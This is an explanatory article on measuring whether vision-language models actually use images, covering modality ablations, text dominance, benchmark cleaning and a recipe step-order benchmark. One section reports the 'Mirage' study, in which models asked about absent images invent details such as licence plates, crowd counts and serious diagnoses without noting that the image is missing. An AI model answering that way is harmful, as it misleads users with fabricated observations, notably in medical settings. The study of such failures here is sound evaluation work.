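# Do vision-language models use the image when they plan? Modality ablations and the evidence for text dominance

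## What does it mean for a model to use the image when it plans?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Research papers also call these models LVLMs (large vision-language models) or MLLMs (multimodal large language models). Given a chore and a photograph of a room, a vision-language model can write a plan, which is an ordered list of steps. Researchers have tried these models as planners for household robots, cars and grid puzzles. They have also used recipes and manuals to test whether the models can work out which steps depend on which.

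In most of these settings, the model receives the image along with an instruction, a list of permitted actions, and often a description of the scene. A good plan may therefore come from the text alone. Determining whether it does is difficult, partly because "using the image" can mean several things, and a model can do one of them without the others.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can process it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual method. A vision encoder cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors through layers in which each patch can take in information from all the others. A smaller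 component, the projector, then converts the results into vectors of the size that the language model takes as input. According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient, most current models follow this design and put the resulting visual tokens in one sequence with the prompt's tokens. Some models instead add cross-attention layers, through which the text tokens take in information from the visual ones.

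According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, producing 4,096 vectors. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, so each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. An onion at the back of a kitchen counter might fill one or two of them. Smaller patches keep more detail but lengthen the sequence and require more computation.

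The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. With *v* for the visual tokens and *t* for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

where the prompt sits among the earlier tokens. Nothing in this formula forces the probabilities to depend on *v*. A language model has a probability for every possible next word without any picture at all, and if the visual tokens leave those probabilities where they were, the image is an input in name only.

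### Preconditions, effects and partial orders

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of a planning problem that is much older than these models. The problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain lists the facts that can be true or false and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be carried out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition*, wrote seventeen kitchen actions in this form. Their robot can pour an ingredient into a pan only if it is holding the ingredient and standing where the pan is. The effect is that the ingredient is in the pan.

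The order of a plan follows from these conditions. A step that produces what another step needs has to come first. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cake recipe in which all the ingredients must be in the bowl before the cook stirs the mixture, but the flour and the ground almonds can be added in either order. Order also matters when a step destroys a condition that another step needs. Kanazawa and colleagues allow their robot to move only when the stove and the tap are off, so if it lights the stove too early, it has to turn the stove off again before it can go and fetch water.

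A plan is therefore often a partial order. In *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Minton, Bresina and Drummond contrast this with a total order, in which every step has a fixed place relative to every other. They credit the idea of partial order to Sacerdoti, who in 1975 wanted to keep planning programs from committing to an order too soon. Any complete sequence that respects the partial order is a linearization of it. Three steps with no constraints between them have six linearizations, and ten such steps have more than 3.5 million. A printed recipe is one linearization, so its numbering usually suggests more constraints than the cooking imposes.

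A plan can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, with steps as points and dependencies as arrows. The graph has no cycles because a step that depended on its own outcome, even indirectly, could never begin. *MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) uses this graph to define step-order judgement as deciding whether one step must come before another, must come after it, or is independent of it.

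The image usually supplies the initial state of the planning problem. Classical planning programs receive that state as a list of facts. In what Merler and colleagues call visual planning, the model gets no such list and has to work out the starting facts from the first image.

How much the image matters also depends on the level of the actions being planned. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates low-level actions, such as "move forward 0.1 m", which a robot can execute directly, from high-level ones, such as finding a hand towel, which break down into turning, scanning and moving. Someone who knows bathrooms could write a decent high-level plan for fetching a towel without seeing the room. But the number of degrees to turn depends on where the towel hangs, which a prompt seldom states.

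### One kitchen, three versions

Suppose someone wants to fry onions, which requires chopping them and heating oil. Neither step depends on the other, so the graph has two arrows, both pointing to the frying step. A vision-language model receives a photograph of the counter and a line of text, and must determine whether chopping has to come before frying in this kitchen.

In one version, the prompt states that the onions are whole, and the photograph shows whole onions. The image is redundant because it adds no information about the answer beyond what the text gives.

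If the statement is removed and the prompt names only the dish, only the picture shows whether the onions are whole or already chopped. If they are chopped, the effect of chopping already holds and the plan can omit that step. Robotics researchers have been concerned about this problem for years. *Identifying Object States in Cooking-Related Images* (2018) gives the example of a robot chef that must wash, slice and dice a tomato if it arrives whole. Recipes are prone to this problem because, as Kanazawa and colleagues point out, they aren't written for a particular kitchen.

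In the last version, there are two bowls on the counter, one blue and one white. One holds chopped onions and the other whole ones, and the prompt asks for the onions from the blue bowl. The model needs the prompt to know which bowl to use and the photograph to know whether the onions in it are already chopped. Sadana, Lal and Zhou (2025), in *ISO-BENCH*, describe a similar demand in ordinary instructions, where a picture shows someone coating chicken cutlets and a written step says to fry them. The model must connect the two to see that the pictured step comes first.

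Information theory makes the difference between the versions exact. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies partial information decomposition to these models. This technique divides the information that two inputs provide about an outcome into four parts: what both provide, what only the image provides, what only the text provides, and what is available only from the two together (synergy). Suppose chopped and whole onions are equally likely, one coin toss decides which bowl holds which, and another decides which bowl the prompt names. The right answer then carries one bit of information, enough to settle a single yes-or-no question.

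| Version | What the prompt gives | What the photograph gives | Where the bit lies | What the photograph adds to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text settles it | State of the onions | State of the onions | In both inputs | 0 bits |
| Picture settles it | The dish | State of the onions | In the image only | 1 bit |
| Both needed | Which bowl to use | Contents of each bowl | In the combination | 1 bit |

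The last column is the sum of the image-only and synergistic parts. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) states this relation in general form. With two bowls, neither the photograph nor the prompt provides any information on its own.

In real kitchens, whole and chopped onions are not equally common. Suppose that 95% of counters hold whole onions. A model that always answers "chop first" is then right 95% of the time without using the photograph. It can rely on a text prior, which is information in the prompt or a learned regularity of language that lets it guess the answer without the image. The photograph now provides only about 0.29 bits of information about the answer, and a model that read every photograph perfectly would score only five percentage points higher.

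The question matters mainly because a plan written without regard to the picture can be fluent and usually right, but fail in unusual scenes, where a camera is most useful. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, illustrate this with an incomplete caption about women playing something on a beach. "Volleyball" is the natural guess, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. Some failures of this kind do little harm, such as chopping onions twice, but a robot following an ordinary cooking plan could start a fire by lighting the stove under a cloth left on the hob.

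### Four questions

Four questions hide in the phrase "use the image":

- Does the image hold information that the text lacks?
- Does the output change when the image changes?
- Does the image improve the result?
- Does the model combine the two inputs?

Whether the image adds information to the text depends only on the task, so people can check this without running a model. Fang and colleagues have annotators list the visual cues relevant to the answer and count how many the text already expresses. They call the fraction of cues expressed in the text cross-modal coverage. When coverage is 1, the image is redundant, and producing the same plan with and without it is not an error.

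One can keep the words, swap the photograph of whole onions for one of chopped onions, and compare the plans. A different plan shows that the image has some effect, but not that the model read it correctly, since a model that mistook the chopped onions for rice would also write a different plan. If the plan doesn't change, the image may have had no influence, or the model may have mistaken the chopped onions for whole ones. Fang and colleagues add a further possibility by separating perception from decision. A model may recognise what is in the picture and still give the answer that the text prior favours.

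Most studies report how much the image improves the model's score. This improvement, called visual gain, is the score with image and text minus the score with text only. Researchers measure it with a modality ablation, a test that removes or replaces one modality (one kind of input). A gain of zero can mean that the image was redundant, that the model ignored it, or that the model misread it. The gain can also be zero when the image does influence the answers, if it corrects as many as it makes wrong.

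Combination, or cross-modal interaction, is the most demanding of the four. It means that image and text together have an effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. A model can have a large visual gain without this interaction. For example, when the prompt names only the dish, the photograph alone decides the answer. With two bowls, the model has to combine the inputs, because the words "blue bowl" should push the answer towards chopping with one photograph and away from it with the other. A model that only adds separate effects of text and image can't do this, since the words would push the answer the same way with both photographs.

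Xiu and colleagues similarly point out that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model succeeded by combining its inputs or by relying on one of them. The bits in the kitchen table describe the task, but Xiu and colleagues' decomposition describes the model's behaviour, because it uses the model's predictions in place of the correct answers. A task can require pure synergy even if a model's answers depend on the text alone.

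### Three findings called text dominance

"Text dominance" commonly refers to the suspicion that these models rely more on text than on images, but researchers use this term or similar ones for three different findings.

A model shows no visual gain when it does as well from text alone as from text and image. If the prompt already gives the state of the onions, even a flawless model would show no visual gain.

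Another test puts the text and the image in conflict. Suppose the prompt says the onions are chopped, but the photograph shows them whole. A model that leaves out the chopping has followed the text, a tendency that Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) call "blind faith in text" in *Words or Vision*. They collect the model's answers from the image alone, from the text alone and from both, and keep the cases where the two single-input answers differ. Their text preference ratio is the share of combined answers that match the text-only answer, out of those that match either single-input answer. A high ratio is not always a fault, because the text is sometimes right. It matters for safety when someone else controls the text, and Deng and colleagues give the example of a phishing site that plants a false brand name in its page's code. But a conflict test doesn't show what a model does when the text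 doesn't mention the relevant detail, which is more common in planning.

The remaining finding is about attention, the weights with which a model mixes information from earlier tokens into the next one. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) divide the average attention that a text token receives by the average for a token of the other input, and call a result above 1 text dominance. This ratio depends heavily on the number of tokens. If a prompt has 32 text tokens and an image of 256 visual tokens, and each group receives half of the attention, the ratio is 8, even though the image as a whole gets as much attention as the text. Wu and colleagues treat such figures as diagnostic, not as causal measures of a modality's importance. One visual token that receives little attention might be enough to establish that the onions are chopped, while another that receives much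 more has no effect on the plan.

A model could do no better with photographs than without them on recipes where the photographs repeat the text. The same model could follow the photograph whenever it conflicts with the text, and still give each word eight times as much attention as each visual token.

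## How do researchers test whether the image matters?

To measure visual gain, researchers run a model twice on the same items, once with the images and once without, and subtract the text-only score from the image-plus-text score. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) calls this difference multi-modal gain, and Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call it the vision-blind gap. The difference is easy to compute, but it is harder to decide what "without the images" should mean and how large the difference must be to be meaningful.

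### The three input conditions

A full modality ablation compares a model's scores with image-plus-text, text-only and image-only inputs. The text-only score shows how much of a task the model can do from the text, including any answer options or permitted actions, but not whether it uses the image when one is provided. For example, if a prompt and a photograph both make clear that the onions are whole, a model might use the photograph when it is available and the prompt when it isn't, and score the same in both cases.

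The image-only condition is hard to set up because a model with no text has no task. One solution is to remove the question but keep the answer options. This can reveal when the image and options alone give away the answer, which the text-only condition misses. For example, if a household agent has to choose among four next steps and only the correct one mentions an object in the photograph, the agent can pick it without knowing what the chore is.

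Some shortcuts go undetected in both conditions. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) searched VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, and found about 1.12 million simple rules that predict the answer. Some 50,000 used only words from the question and 77,000 used only objects in the picture, but roughly 90% combined the two. A model that relied on a combined rule would lose accuracy when either input was removed, so it would show a substantial visual gain even if its understanding of the picture was shallow. Researchers need separate tests for cross-modal interaction to find out how a model combines its inputs.

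### What to put in the image's place

Leaving the image out is the simplest way to create the text-only condition, and it matches what happens when an upload fails. But it also changes the form of the input by removing the visual tokens, and the model may decline to answer. A blank image keeps the visual tokens. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, replaced each picture with a plain grey one of the same size and shape. Noise and blur also keep the visual tokens and let researchers remove the content gradually.

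Grey rectangles and static are unlike the pictures that models normally receive, however, and Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* that models behave unpredictably on them. The researchers prefer to swap in the image from another item, so that the model still receives an ordinary picture, but the wrong one.

The choice of replacement image affects the result. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of replacement and counted how often the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the picture supported the question. The model did this for 74% of blank images, 38% of wrong images from the same field (such as one chest X-ray in place of another) and 24% of images from a different field.

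Substituting another item's image also has a drawback, because that image gives the model wrong information. When Madaan and colleagues tested counting on photographs from the COCO collection, accuracy fell to 4% with the right question and the wrong photograph, compared with 22% when both were wrong. The models probably counted the objects in the wrong photograph. Such a score understates how well the models can do from the text alone, and so overstates how much the image helps.

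Using a mismatched photograph in the text-only condition can almost double the measured visual gain. Suppose 95% of kitchen counters hold whole onions. A model that reads every photograph correctly has a visual gain of 5 points over always answering "chop first". But if the text-only condition includes a photograph of another kitchen and the model bases its answer on it, the answer will be right whenever the two kitchens match, which happens 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The measured gain is then 9.5 points.

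The choice of replacement affects what the experiment measures. Removing the image or using a blank one tests whether a model can do the task without visual content, while swapping in a different image comes closer to testing whether the model follows whatever image it is given.

### Twenty-three benchmarks with shuffled inputs

Madaan and colleagues used swapped inputs to examine 23 visual question-answering benchmarks, which consist of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They ran four conditions: the right image with the right question, a random image with the right question, the right image with a random question, and a random image with a random question. The last condition gives a baseline score for when neither input is useful. Their main results come from a majority vote of three models of different sizes from the Cambrian-1 family, released in 2024.

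Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both inputs. One of them, POPE, pairs questions whose answer is "yes" with questions whose answer is "no" about the same images, so a model that sees only the image can't do better than chance. The vote scored 90% on POPE with both inputs, 56% with only the question and 50% with only the image.

On many of the other benchmarks, one input was enough to score well above chance. The question alone beat the random baseline by 35 points on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and by 26 points on GQA, which covers everyday scenes. On MMBench the image alone beat the baseline by 41 points, because the model could often pick the option that fitted the picture without knowing the question. Madaan and colleagues think benchmark designers inadvertently let in questions that models could answer from the picture alone while trying to remove those they could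 answer from text alone.

Average scores also hid differences between types of question. On COCO as a whole, a model given only the question scored barely above the baseline, but on questions about relative location it scored 54% against a baseline of 32%. A planning benchmark that mixes object search, step order and navigation could hide similar differences if it reports only the average gain from adding the image.

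These results depend on the models as well as the benchmarks. Madaan and colleagues repeated part of the study on newer models, including Qwen3-VL from late 2025, and found similar patterns. They also point out that multiple-choice questions encourage both failures, because the options give a model something to match.

### A caption in place of the image

Researchers sometimes replace the image with a text description, which tests whether the model can reason about the scene from text. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes this from removing the image without a replacement, which tests whether the model can answer from its priors.

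A model that plans badly from a photograph but well from a caption probably has trouble reading the photograph, while one that plans badly from both may be unable to plan. These inferences depend on the quality of the caption. In *MindCube* (2025), a benchmark about the layout of scenes seen from a few viewpoints, models did worse with captions than with the original images, and worst with brief captions. The images may have given the models information that is hard to put into words, or the captions may merely have left out details needed to answer the questions. A caption can also include too much, by stating the one fact that the planner would otherwise have to find. For example, "a counter with whole onions, which need chopping" already states a step of the plan.

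### Removing the image before training

All of these tests change the input to a trained model to measure how much that model relies on the image. Researchers can also train a model without images from the start, which measures how much of the answer a model can learn to infer from the text alone.

Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a language model with no vision, on the text of a benchmark's own test questions. They split the questions into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four, so no model was scored on questions it had trained on. On VSI-Bench, which has questions about the layout of rooms in videos, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. The model had learned regularities in the answers, such as that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". An ordinary test without images, which doesn't include this training, would have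 missed most of these regularities.

The same training made almost no difference on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, even though GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. This suggests that GPT-4o answers them from general knowledge rather than by exploiting quirks of the test.

Researchers can also retrain a model and compare how much it improves with and without the visual input. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made in the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement came from learning what answers to expect.

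If a model retrained on text alone does well, the text must contain the answer or enough clues to it. Poor performance is weaker evidence that the text lacks them, because the model may only have been too small or trained too briefly. Neither result shows whether another model, which has the image, uses it.

### One hundred items

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 step-order questions, each with a photograph. The model gets 60 right from the text alone and 62 right from the text and photograph together.

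| | Right with the image | Wrong with the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without the image** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Wrong without the image** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The model may be using the photographs even though the visual gain is only 2 points. When they were added, correctness changed on 22 items, with 12 becoming right and 10 becoming wrong. The number of changed answers could be higher, since the model may have swapped one wrong answer for another on some of the 28 items it got wrong in both conditions. When the model produces whole plans instead of single answers, much of a plan can change without affecting the score.

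To check whether the 2-point gain is real, researchers can test the differences item by item instead of comparing the two averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual method is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses to compare two models word by word. The test excludes the 78 items with the same result in both conditions, because they don't show which condition is better. If the image makes no difference to accuracy, each of the other 22 is equally likely to favor either condition. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would then occur 83% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck. The split would have to be at least 17 to 5, a gain of 12 points, for that probability to fall below the conventional 5% threshold.

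Pairing the items lowers the standard error of the difference to 4.7 points, from about 6.9 if the two scores were treated as independent, because it removes variation in question difficulty. Even so, the 95% interval for the visual gain runs from about −7 to +11 points. Showing that a true gain of 2 points is above zero would take roughly 2,100 items with the same pattern of answers.

A test of this kind only concerns the gain. It can't establish whether the image caused the 22 changes, because language models usually choose each token with some randomness and may give different answers to the same input. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan had six models attempt 376 middle-school maths problems three times each, with the figure present every time. Depending on the model, 79% to 85% of the problems were answered correctly all three times or incorrectly all three times, and results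 on the rest varied even though the input was the same. At those rates, any two runs would disagree on about 10 to 14 problems in every 100. If the step-order questions behaved the same way, around half of the 22 changes would have happened even if the input had stayed the same.

The remedy is to run each condition several times and compare the disagreement between conditions with the disagreement within them. If image-plus-text runs disagree with one another on 12 items and with text-only runs on 22, the image is probably affecting the outputs, even if the visual gain is near zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero.

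Repeated runs also sharpen the estimate of the gain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Benchmark scores vary partly because of which questions were picked (data variance) and partly because the model answers the same question differently across runs (prediction variance). Averaging over runs reduces only prediction variance, but Wang found that this is usually the larger part when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison with one run per problem can detect a difference of about 8 points. Averaging lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. Many reported visual gains are about that size, so a single run may not be enough to distinguish them from zero.

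### The *Mirage* study

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to models with no image attached. A typical question was "What is the license plate number shown?" GPT-5 judged the responses, and a response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro supplied a Texas plate number and, for another question, reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction, which tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. Medical questions brought out a bias towards serious disease, with diagnoses such as melanoma and heart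 attack from scans that didn't exist. (*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of the same behaviour in a model's internal activity.)

The study then turned to accuracy. Asadi and colleagues took four frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini Pro, 2.5 and 3) and tested them on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images or video frames. They summarise the result as a ratio:

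mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Two further experiments examined where this accuracy comes from. In one, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three of the benchmarks with an added sentence saying that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model answering as if the image were there can exploit hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That's possible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations, such as the added sentence making the model more cautious. Under either explanation, a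 benchmark designer who screens out questions by asking models to guess will miss some that models can answer without the image.

For the other experiment, they trained a small (3-billion-parameter) text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. As with VSI-Bench, this shows that many of the questions can be answered from their text alone, but not that the frontier models or the radiologists answered them that way.

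The mirage score is easy to misread because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. If a model scores 75% on a yes-or-no benchmark with the images and 50% without them, its text-only answers are no better than chance, yet its mirage score is 67% (50/75). One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. Visual gain has a related weakness, because a gain of 25 points means more when only 30 were available than when 80 were. But visual gain is a subtraction, so chance accuracy cancels out.

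The prompts also helped the text-only condition by naming the dataset. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the name raises accuracy without images, presumably because the benchmark was in the models' training data. They also state that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the further accuracy that images added, but their MicroVQA results don't quite fit this claim. On that microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added almost 37 points. On the three benchmarks with published counts, this model's accuracy without images is between 47% and 55% of its accuracy with them, well below the headline range.

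None of the six benchmarks involves planning. Nearly all the answers are a single letter or a short phrase, and many questions test expert knowledge that a language model could have learned from textbooks. A plan for a particular kitchen depends on facts that no textbook contains. The study shows that a model can score well on a task with images without using them, and that a fluent description of a scene is no evidence that the model saw one, but its percentages don't apply to plans for robots or recipes.

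They don't even carry over to all question answering. Croteau and Heffernan chose their 376 maths problems because each needs its figure. When they removed the figures, all six models refused to answer in 95 to 99% of runs. The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Croteau and Heffernan asked for a response with a field in which the model could mark a problem as unsolvable, whereas the *Mirage* benchmark prompts told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer". The models differed too, and a maths problem without its figure is often obviously incomplete. (The plate-number questions had no such instruction, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.)

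### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. Researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With three models and three benchmarks, this removed about three quarters of the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after |
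|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. The set of remaining questions depends on which models took part, so the scores only allow a comparison among those models. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against reading the lower scores as the models' true visual ability.

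Lucky guesses are a bigger problem than that warning suggests. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean will delete those questions even if the text contains no clue. Ahmed and colleagues checked the rule on ten datasets with five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would have flagged 69.9%. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The number of deleted questions is therefore a poor measure of how many a model can answer from text. The rule flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, a more meaningful figure because lucky guesses are rare on them.

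The rule also distorts scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing, which poor visual ability alone would not explain. The cleaned set contains only questions that the model answered incorrectly from the text alone, so whenever it gives the same answer with the image present, it is wrong again. A low score after cleaning may therefore reflect reliance on text, but it also depends on how difficult the remaining questions are.

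Brown and colleagues compare filtering with random removal, a control that B-Clean lacks. When they removed 54% of VSI-Bench with filters aimed at predictable answers, the visual gain of a model trained on similar questions rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same share at random instead, the gain stayed at 12.4 on average. This difference justifies saying that the filters removed the right questions. On MMMU, similar filtering did no better than random removal.

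### Baselines, formats and prompts

A text-only score means little without a baseline. On the 13 spatial benchmarks that Kancheti and colleagues used, random guessing scores 38.8%. With grey images, the reasoning model GThinker scored 44.2%, only about 5 points above chance, and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was at chance. The baseline should also include the best constant answer, since always answering "2" or "chop first" can beat random guessing by a wide margin. A gain from adding images is much easier to interpret when the text-only score is at chance. In *Representing the Unseen* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning about unobserved views, models scored close to chance with the question alone and more than 20 points higher with the images.

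Answer format can change the text-only score just as much. Kancheti and colleagues added the option "Cannot determine from the image" to the same questions with the same grey pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when answering directly, but only 43% when prompted for a chain of thought. GThinker chose it less than 6% of the time. The two models were a few points apart on the original test and 70 points apart with the extra option. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* combines removing the image with switching from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, and concludes that a model can appear to improve a lot without counting the blocks in the picture.

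Most tests mark a model wrong when it declines to answer without an image, even though declining is sensible. This lowers the text-only score and raises the visual gain. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of questions without images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reduced the problem by showing language models two worked examples first. This raised Qwen1.5-72B's average score without images over six benchmarks from 26.9% to 43.6%, so leaving out the examples could have inflated the apparent visual gain by nearly 17 points.

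Training-data contamination has the opposite effect. A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers in training can recall the answers without the images, which shrinks its visual gain. The same 2024 paper checked for this by comparing a vision-language model with the language model inside it. On MMMU, the language model inside Sphinx-X-MoE scored 25.7%. The full model scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them, a visual gain of only 1.2 points. The paper suggests that the full model's 17.9-point lead over its language model without images came from test questions leaking into the multimodal training data.

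Besides leakage, training on images could also explain such a jump. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) gave models written descriptions of scenes instead of pictures, and there too the vision-language models beat the language models they were built on. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 45.5% against 42.6% for its base language model. The paper attributes the difference to training on images, which may teach a model how rooms are usually laid out. If so, images matter during training even if they add little at test time. "Text-only" can therefore mean either the vision-language model without its image or the language model by itself, and a study has to state which one it used.

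The prompt is the remaining confound, and in planning it may be the largest. Researchers normally write one prompt and then add or remove the picture, so the prompt suits one condition better than the other. A prompt written for a language model may list every object in the room, which leaves little for a photograph to add. If the prompt includes "use the photograph to find the towel", the model can't follow that instruction in the text-only condition. In the *Mirage* guessing experiment, even one sentence about the missing image changed the score. A fairer test uses a prompt written for each condition, then repeats the comparison with the prompts swapped to measure how much of the gain comes from the wording.

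## Do pictures help models judge which step comes first?

Illustrated recipes suit a full modality ablation well because each step has both a description and a photograph. Researchers can show a model either one, or both, and ask whether one step has to come before another. MATEO, a benchmark that Roccabruna and colleagues released in February 2026, does this for general vision-language models and is the most direct test of whether pictures help them judge step order.

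Text alone helps a model judge which step comes first, but not enough for it to judge reliably. Lal and colleagues asked language models questions such as "Must Step 8 happen before Step 10?" about written recipes. Half of the questions concerned dependent steps and half independent ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of pairs a model calls dependent that really are) with recall (the share of dependent pairs it finds). When nine models gave only an answer, none scored above 0.60. Most tended to call steps dependent, and GPT-4o recognised 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. The best result, 0.80, came from o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

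A picture can supply information that a recipe's text leaves out. In *Multi-modal Cooking Workflow Construction for Food Recipes*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a step whose text doesn't mention where the strawberries go, although the photographs show it. In another example, the photographs of two steps look alike, and only the words "in another bowl" show that the steps are independent. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a recipe's dependency graph. Its average F1 (out of 100) was 75.5 from text, 62.2 from images and 80.4 from both. But when the network placed the text and image vectors side by side without letting them interact, the score with both was 76.1, only 0.6 points above text alone.

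### Three hundred Italian recipes

The MATEO recipes come from GialloZafferano, an Italian cooking website whose publisher agreed to release them for research. A recipe has about 16 steps, each with a description and a professional photograph of the action or its result, taken from almost directly above.

Roccabruna and colleagues hired 54 native Italian speakers through a crowdsourcing platform to identify which recipe steps depend on which. The annotators saw the whole recipe and drew arrows between its steps. They annotated 315 recipes, and the researchers discarded 15 for poor quality.

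People find this task hard too. Annotators had to score at least 65% on two test recipes before they could start, and about three quarters of a trial group of 25 had scored lower. Those who took part agreed well with one another (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this figure comes from the qualifying recipes, and Roccabruna and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high. They couldn't afford several annotators for each of the other recipes. The paper gives no human score on the questions the models answered, so the best achievable score could be well below 1.

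The models are given much less information than the annotators were. They see two steps, labelled A and B, without the recipe's title or any of its other steps. Both steps are shown as descriptions, as photographs, or as both, whereas ISO-BENCH shows one step as a picture and the other as text. The questions refer only to "Step A" and "Step B", so including them in the image-only condition reveals nothing about the food.

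### Three questions, asked twice

For each pair of steps, A and B, the model answers three questions: whether A must come before B, whether A must come after B, and whether the two can be done in parallel. It can answer yes, no or "I don't know" to each. Its answers are usable only if it says yes to one question and no to the other two.

Roccabruna and colleagues then swap the steps and ask again. The model gets credit for a dependent pair only if it answers "before" in the recipe's order and "after" in the swapped order, and for an independent pair only if it answers "independent" both times. Without the swap, a model that always answered "before" would get every dependent pair right. Inconsistent answers were common in Lal and colleagues' test, where all nine models changed their answers in at least 20% of cases when the question switched from "before" to "after".

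The double requirement makes the test hard to pass by guessing. A model that flipped a coin for each of the six answers would get a pair right one time in 64, and one that picked a relation at random each time would get it right one time in nine.

The researchers tried five prompts. The baseline contains only the two steps and the questions. Another version adds instructions that define the three relations, and a third adds three worked examples. In the chain-of-thought version, the model writes out what each step requires and produces, then names one relation instead of answering three questions. The self-reflection version also tells the model to check its reasoning before giving a final answer.

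### Scores for six models

The table gives each model's best score, out of 1, over the five prompts. Roccabruna and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on only 20% of the test set to save money. That portion doesn't seem unusually easy, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B's best setup scored 0.66 on it and 0.68 on the full test set.

| Model | Text-only | Image-only | Image-plus-text | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
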